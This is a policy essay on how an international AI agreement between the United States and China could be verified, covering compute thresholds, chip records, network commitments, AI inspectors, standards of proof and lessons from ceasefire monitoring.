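During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House named them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that by 17 November, nearly eight weeks after the agreement, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel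 or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary says both leaders accepted that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The pledge resembles the Minsk agreements, which banned firing without defining a violation. Nobody could verify the pledge unless the two governments agreed on what counts as a major operation and how much a human has to do.

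### What an agreement could limit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists rules that states might want. These could require states to test advanced models regularly for dangerous capabilities, publish the results, or stop developing a model while its risks are unmanageable. They could also restrict advanced models built for military purposes.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a narrower agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any large training run, the computation that produces an AI model, and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, and each would have warning of what the other was building.

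Such a rule needs a definition of "large". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that negotiators can limit either the total number of operations or the number of operations per second. They could, for example, choose a total of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act for models that may pose systemic risk. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach that limit in 10⁶ seconds, or less than 12 days, and 1,000 chips reach it in about 116 days. Enforcing a limit on the total therefore means adding up work over months and perhaps over several sites. A limit on speed is easier to check, but a developer could stay below it and still train the model by taking longer.

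Any fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers can now produce strong models with a fraction of the computation that earlier models needed. States would have to keep adjusting the threshold and eventually test what the models can do as well.

### The evidence for checking it

Baker and colleagues break verification down into four questions:

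1. Did the declared computation take place as declared?
2. Did it follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do anything else?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre?

A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will pick the easiest. If verifiers would detect a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, their chance of catching a determined cheat is about 20 per cent.

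| Evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and spot checks | Chips missing from their declared sites | Smuggled chips and chips sold before the registry began |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling and power supply | Nothing about what the chips compute |
| Power meters and similar sensors | More work than the site declared | Small runs fit inside the margin of error |
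| Records signed by AI chips | The code, data and model behind a result | Hackers may break the chips' security |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Much of the equipment does not exist yet |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether anyone added, removed or altered chips | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any violation, including a hidden site | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

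Chips could sign a certificate for each result, much as some cameras sign photographs. Many AI chips already have part of the necessary technology, confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed area that even the chip's owner cannot read. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a government. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technology. Manufacturers cannot repair most flaws in a finished chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

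Separate devices avoid this problem. Network taps could record data passing between chips, and verifiers could compare the recordings with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust, but it does not address hidden clusters.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how a state could use such recordings without revealing its secrets.

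1. Equipment in the state's data centre produces cryptographic commitments while the chips work. These are short strings, similar to hashes, that fix the data without disclosing it.
2. The other state receives the commitments.
3. The inspected state later loads the original data into a neutral data centre that both states have built and examined.
4. Software there checks that the data matches the commitments and tests whether the computation followed the rules.
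5. Both states receive the result, and the software deletes the data.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Network equipment might take only months to design and install, whereas a new security feature inside the chips would take years to spread. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after those five years. The Shenzhen pledge is closer to a rule on AI in weapons than to a limit on training.

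Whistleblower programmes could provide evidence much sooner than verification methods that need new technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that whistleblowers are likely to come forward, because states would sign such a treaty only amid widespread concern about AI. The argument is weaker for states where people risk prison for reporting military secrets.

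### AI as analyst and inspector

AI could do some of the analysis by combining chip inventories, power readings and satellite images and flagging sites that use more electricity than their declared work requires. The proposed fusion centre in Ukraine would similarly combine seismic signals with drone footage. In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Annett (2026) sees a similar use for pattern recognition and anomaly detection in biological arms control, but holds that people must still decide whether a state has complied.

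Better analysis also makes states more wary of sharing data, which can make agreement harder. Daley notes that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A state may then provide less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

An AI system could also act as a neutral inspector that sees both sides' secrets and reports only a verdict. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) requires that the model keep no memory after the task, that controls prevent private data from leaving, and that the model give only answers the parties approved beforehand. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds secure hardware that produces tamper-resistant evidence of what the model did, which several verifiers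 can check. Such an inspector could read a laboratory's training code and report only whether it broke a rule. It can make mistakes, and someone may be able to deceive or subvert it.

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit, but about 8,000 of them could reveal a kilobyte. Baker and colleagues warn that outputs of a few kilobytes could leak algorithms, so an agreement would need to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

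The same design might help when the parties to a ceasefire cannot agree on how much raw drone footage to share. An AI inspector could examine the footage and tell both commands only whether a howitzer stood in the closed zone. Neither army would learn where the other's trenches were, but both would have to trust a verdict they could not check against the footage.

### Records and sensors

Nobody could settle the charge that Thailand had staged the videos, because Thailand held the Cambodian soldier's phone and no independent examiner tested its files. Records are harder to dispute if the device signs them as it makes them, because a later holder cannot then alter them unnoticed. Harack et al. and Baker et al. reach the same conclusion for AI, but they argue from computer security rather than from ceasefires.

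Nikon's camera signed a picture it had not taken, and a chip could similarly sign a plausible but false description of its computation if its software misidentified the work. The parties should therefore agree in advance on how to treat older records when someone discovers a flaw. Otherwise an accused state could cite the flaw to dismiss years of authentic logs.

Verifying a limit on training also requires complete records. A camera's signature does not show whether its owner deleted other pictures, but that seldom matters when checking whether one photograph is authentic. A state, however, could hide a training run by submitting only true records and omitting those of the run. Baker and colleagues outline chips whose owners could not delete certificates or avoid making them. A nightly list of hashes would similarly expose gaps in a ceasefire mission's archive.

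Independent channels are a second safeguard, as they were when seismic and infrasound sensors recorded explosions in the open war in Ukraine. Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. If three channels each miss 40 per cent of violations, and they fail independently, all three miss only 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. If one bribed engineer can disable two of them, verifiers again miss 40 per cent. Listing who could corrupt each channel is therefore more useful than counting the channels. The same crew may maintain the power meters and network taps in a building, but a whistleblower's testimony does not depend on that crew.

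Who owns the sensors matters as much as how many there are. The OSCE's satellite images came from the United States and the European Union, and the Thai and Cambodian armies chose what observers saw. For AI, Baker and colleagues want both sides to use identical devices with simple, public designs, and to take apart a random sample of them. Harack and colleagues suggest the parties could make the devices together, since a network tap does not need the most advanced chips. Each side could also keep its own copy of the commitments, so neither could change them later.

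Joint ownership does not remove the fear of spying. In the Donbas, some people suspected the parties of watching the monitors' video feeds. Harack and colleagues consider small data centres in shipping containers, which an army could move to secret locations while sensors inside kept reporting. A rival might locate the containers by setting off a minor earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and noting exactly when each container's sensors reacted. Less precise sensors would reduce the risk. Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore what they were not supposed to see.

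### Who may name a violator, and on what proof

The OSCE mission could not name violators, and the Thai–Cambodian agreements named nobody to decide which information was false. Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily repeat both omissions, because much of the research concerns how to detect a violation. Baker and colleagues explicitly leave aside which organisation should do the verification. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. The IAEA checks compliance and then refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the Security Council. This spares inspectors from having to impose penalties, but a permanent member of the Council could veto action against itself.

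*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, compares inspection arrangements in arms control. They found that the number of parties best predicted the type of inspection and that institutions played a disproportionate role between adversaries. They recommend that governments begin by overseeing laboratories under bilateral agreements while building a multilateral body. Experience with ceasefires is a reason to write the rule for reaching findings before the first allegation, because when a joint commission works by consensus, an accused party can block any finding against itself.

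The standard of proof is a political choice too. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept rather than a scientific finding. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

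An AI agreement could set different standards of proof for different responses. A modest suspicion might justify a question, while a sanction might require near certainty. Experience with ceasefires suggests writing these standards into the agreement, because otherwise a reluctant guarantor can keep asking for more proof.

Violations of an AI agreement may be hard to attribute because a company could train a prohibited model on chips rented from another company in a third country, with or without a government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations on their own equipment, which they would be expected to notice before an international body did. If the provider or government reports a violation, the customer is probably to blame, and if it stays silent, it may be complicit. A ceasefire could apply the same rule to militias,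 so that a commander who promptly reported a rogue unit would have a better claim to innocence than one who waited for monitors to discover the attack. The rule would also cast suspicion on a provider that was merely careless, so a failure to report isn't proof of complicity.

### Inspectors and interference

Alexander Hug, formerly of the OSCE mission, wanted technology used only alongside patrols, and verifying an agreement on AI would need people too. The system that Harack and colleagues describe can check only rules that software can apply to digital records, and it cannot by itself verify a model that uses outside tools such as the internet. People would have to notice an unlisted room or a technician who gives inconsistent answers.

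*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that international inspectors install their own cameras to confirm that nobody swaps or modifies chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds staff interviews as spot checks on what a government reports. A permanent presence with a narrow task has a Cold War precedent. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile.

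Inspectors may be harder to recruit for an AI agreement than for a ceasefire. A ceasefire mission can train a retired officer to recognise a howitzer in a few days, but an AI inspectorate would compete for staff with the companies it inspects. AMC (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, estimates that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits staff to seven years, and already loses expertise as a result.

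Interference with monitors should itself be a violation, because in the Donbas it was an easy way to keep the mission from observing. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive breach, and that an AI agreement could make refusal a breach of procedure. Harack and colleagues go further. Any of their containers that lost contact for a set number of seconds would automatically have to come in for reinspection, whatever the reason, so nobody would need to prove intent.

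Honest operators would sometimes trigger such a rule, because equipment fails. If a site has 100 sensors and each is out of order 1 per cent of the time, on average one is down at any moment, which should call only for a repair. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more are down at once is less than one in a million. A power cut could disable them all together, but it would also stop the AI chips. It would be suspicious if the sensors stopped working while the chips kept running, and a meter at the electricity substation outside could reveal this.

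### How long a response can take

The 72-hour deadline in the reported plan for Ukraine could reward an accused army for prolonging an argument over evidence. A party accused of violating an AI agreement would have the same incentive, although AI training is slower than shelling. Daley cautions that a regime provides information but no warning if it detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

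Suppose a secret training run takes 90 days and verifiers check records every 30 days. In the worst case, they notice an anomaly on day 30. They allow ten days for an explanation and 30 for an investigation, so they reach a finding on day 70. If the accused state can delay the process by three weeks, it will finish the model before the finding.

Verifiers could check more often, though Baker and colleagues estimate that doubling the speed of detection roughly doubles the cost. They also set out responses to ambiguous evidence that escalate from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers. A fixed timetable for these steps would make it harder to stall. A shutdown that lasts until the dispute ends would reverse the incentive to stall, because the accused state would lose a day of computing for every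 day of argument.

That rule would make forgery more attractive, because a rival could halt a competitor's training for weeks by publishing convincing false logs. A fake video of an attack could similarly provoke return fire in the first 24 hours of the Ukrainian plan. An agreement should therefore require evidence from a second, independent channel before it stops anyone's computers.

### A worked example: the leaked logs

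Suppose two states have signed an agreement like Daley's, which requires them to declare large training runs. A newspaper publishes logs that seem to show an undeclared three-month run at a declared data centre in one of the states. The accused government replies that somebody used AI to write the logs. This claim is plausible, since logs are text, which is easier to fabricate than video.

The odds method used earlier for a video of a shelling also works here. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a secret run. All the figures are invented.

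| Evidence | Chance if there was a secret run | Chance if there was none | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1:19 | 5% |
| The logs appear | 20% | 5% | 4:19 | 17% |
| The government calls them forged | 100% | 100% | 4:19 | 17% |
| Jointly owned power meters show more work than declared | 70% | 7% | 40:19 | 68% |
| The government refuses a check that would reveal only a verdict | 90% | 9% | 400:19 | 95% |

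The denial shouldn't affect the verifiers' judgment, because any government would deny the accusation. The logs alone justify a question but no penalty. Together with the power readings, they justify a focused investigation, and with the refusal as well, the evidence might meet a high standard of proof.

A refusal is weaker evidence of a violation if the check would have exposed secrets, because an innocent government has good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its most advanced models. If 45 per cent of innocent governments would refuse such a check, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation only from 68 to 81 per cent. Designing checks to protect secrets therefore also makes a refusal stronger evidence.

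Cooperation could clear the accused state. Suppose 10 per cent of guilty governments would accept the check and half of those would pass it by deception, while 90 per cent of innocent ones would accept and pass. An innocent state is then 18 times as likely to accept and pass as a guilty one, so a pass lowers the probability of guilt from 68 to about 10 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the logs and the power readings are independent. But a forger who had seen the meter data could write logs to fit an innocent surge in electricity use, just as someone attached an AI-generated clip to the real strike on Evin prison. If the surge would then appear in 35 per cent of cases without a secret run, it only doubles the odds of a secret run, and the probability given both pieces of evidence is 30 per cent. Investigators would need to find out who had access to the readings.

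Commitments made during the three months could show whether the logs were authentic. If the newspaper had the underlying data and it matched the commitments from the site's network equipment, an outside forger could not have made it. If it did not match, the leaked data was not an unaltered copy of that site's recorded traffic. A mismatch would let the government rebut the newspaper's evidence, but it would not rule out a secret run, since the work could have been done elsewhere.

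### Where the comparison fails

AI limits are in some respects easier to verify than a ban on firing. A ceasefire line can run for hundreds of kilometres, and a crew can fire a mortar and leave within minutes. Large data centres are few and stay in one place, and a big training run lasts for weeks or months. Verifiers could install permanent equipment at each known site and would have far more time than a patrol looking for a mortar crew.

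The advantage may not last. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to spread a training run across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors, which anyone can buy, match 33 AI chips of the same period, so a strict limit would apply to computers in ordinary homes and offices. A bilateral agreement would also not automatically cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne reports that the United States moved in November to restrict the use of advanced chips at such sites.

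In ceasefires, much of the evidence against a party comes from people on the receiving end, such as the farmer whose field was shelled. A secret training run leaves no physical damage or injured witnesses, and the inspected state owns the chips, runs the network and writes the logs. The most worrying forgeries would therefore be those that make the accused look innocent. Baker and colleagues discuss a test in which verifiers rerun random parts of a declared computation to check that the results match, and they warn that a state might fake records that pass it. Ceasefires offer little guidance on this problem, because documented wartime fakes mostly invent successes, enemy losses or attacks, and seldom show a party's own compliance.

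It is also much harder to tell permitted activity from prohibited activity under an AI agreement than under a ceasefire. An observer who sees a mortar in a closed zone has seen a violation, but AMC points out that the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is more subjective than identifying a mortar.

The public would see almost none of the evidence under an AI agreement. GeoConfirmed could expose a fake flag-raising at Bilyi Kolodiaz because anyone could compare the footage with satellite images, but only a small cleared group could examine a laboratory's training records. A forged log might fool fewer people than a viral video, since specialists would do most of the arguing. Outsiders also couldn't catch the specialists' mistakes. Daley suggests a panel that both sides trust, which would protect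 its methods but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

Doubts about verification would probably harm an AI agreement earlier than they harm a ceasefire. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Opponents of a nuclear test ban did this with the idea of muffling an underground explosion inside a large cavity. The technique was real, but they assumed conditions that made it easy. A spokesman who calls an authentic video fake wants to escape blame for one ceasefire violation, whereas this tactic could prevent an AI agreement from being signed.

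Armies usually accept a ceasefire because each side sees some benefit in a pause. Daley argues that two states might exchange warnings about AI for a similar reason if neither expects a short lead to last. But if a lead could bring a lasting monopoly, the leading state would have little reason to let anyone monitor it, no matter how good the evidence might be.
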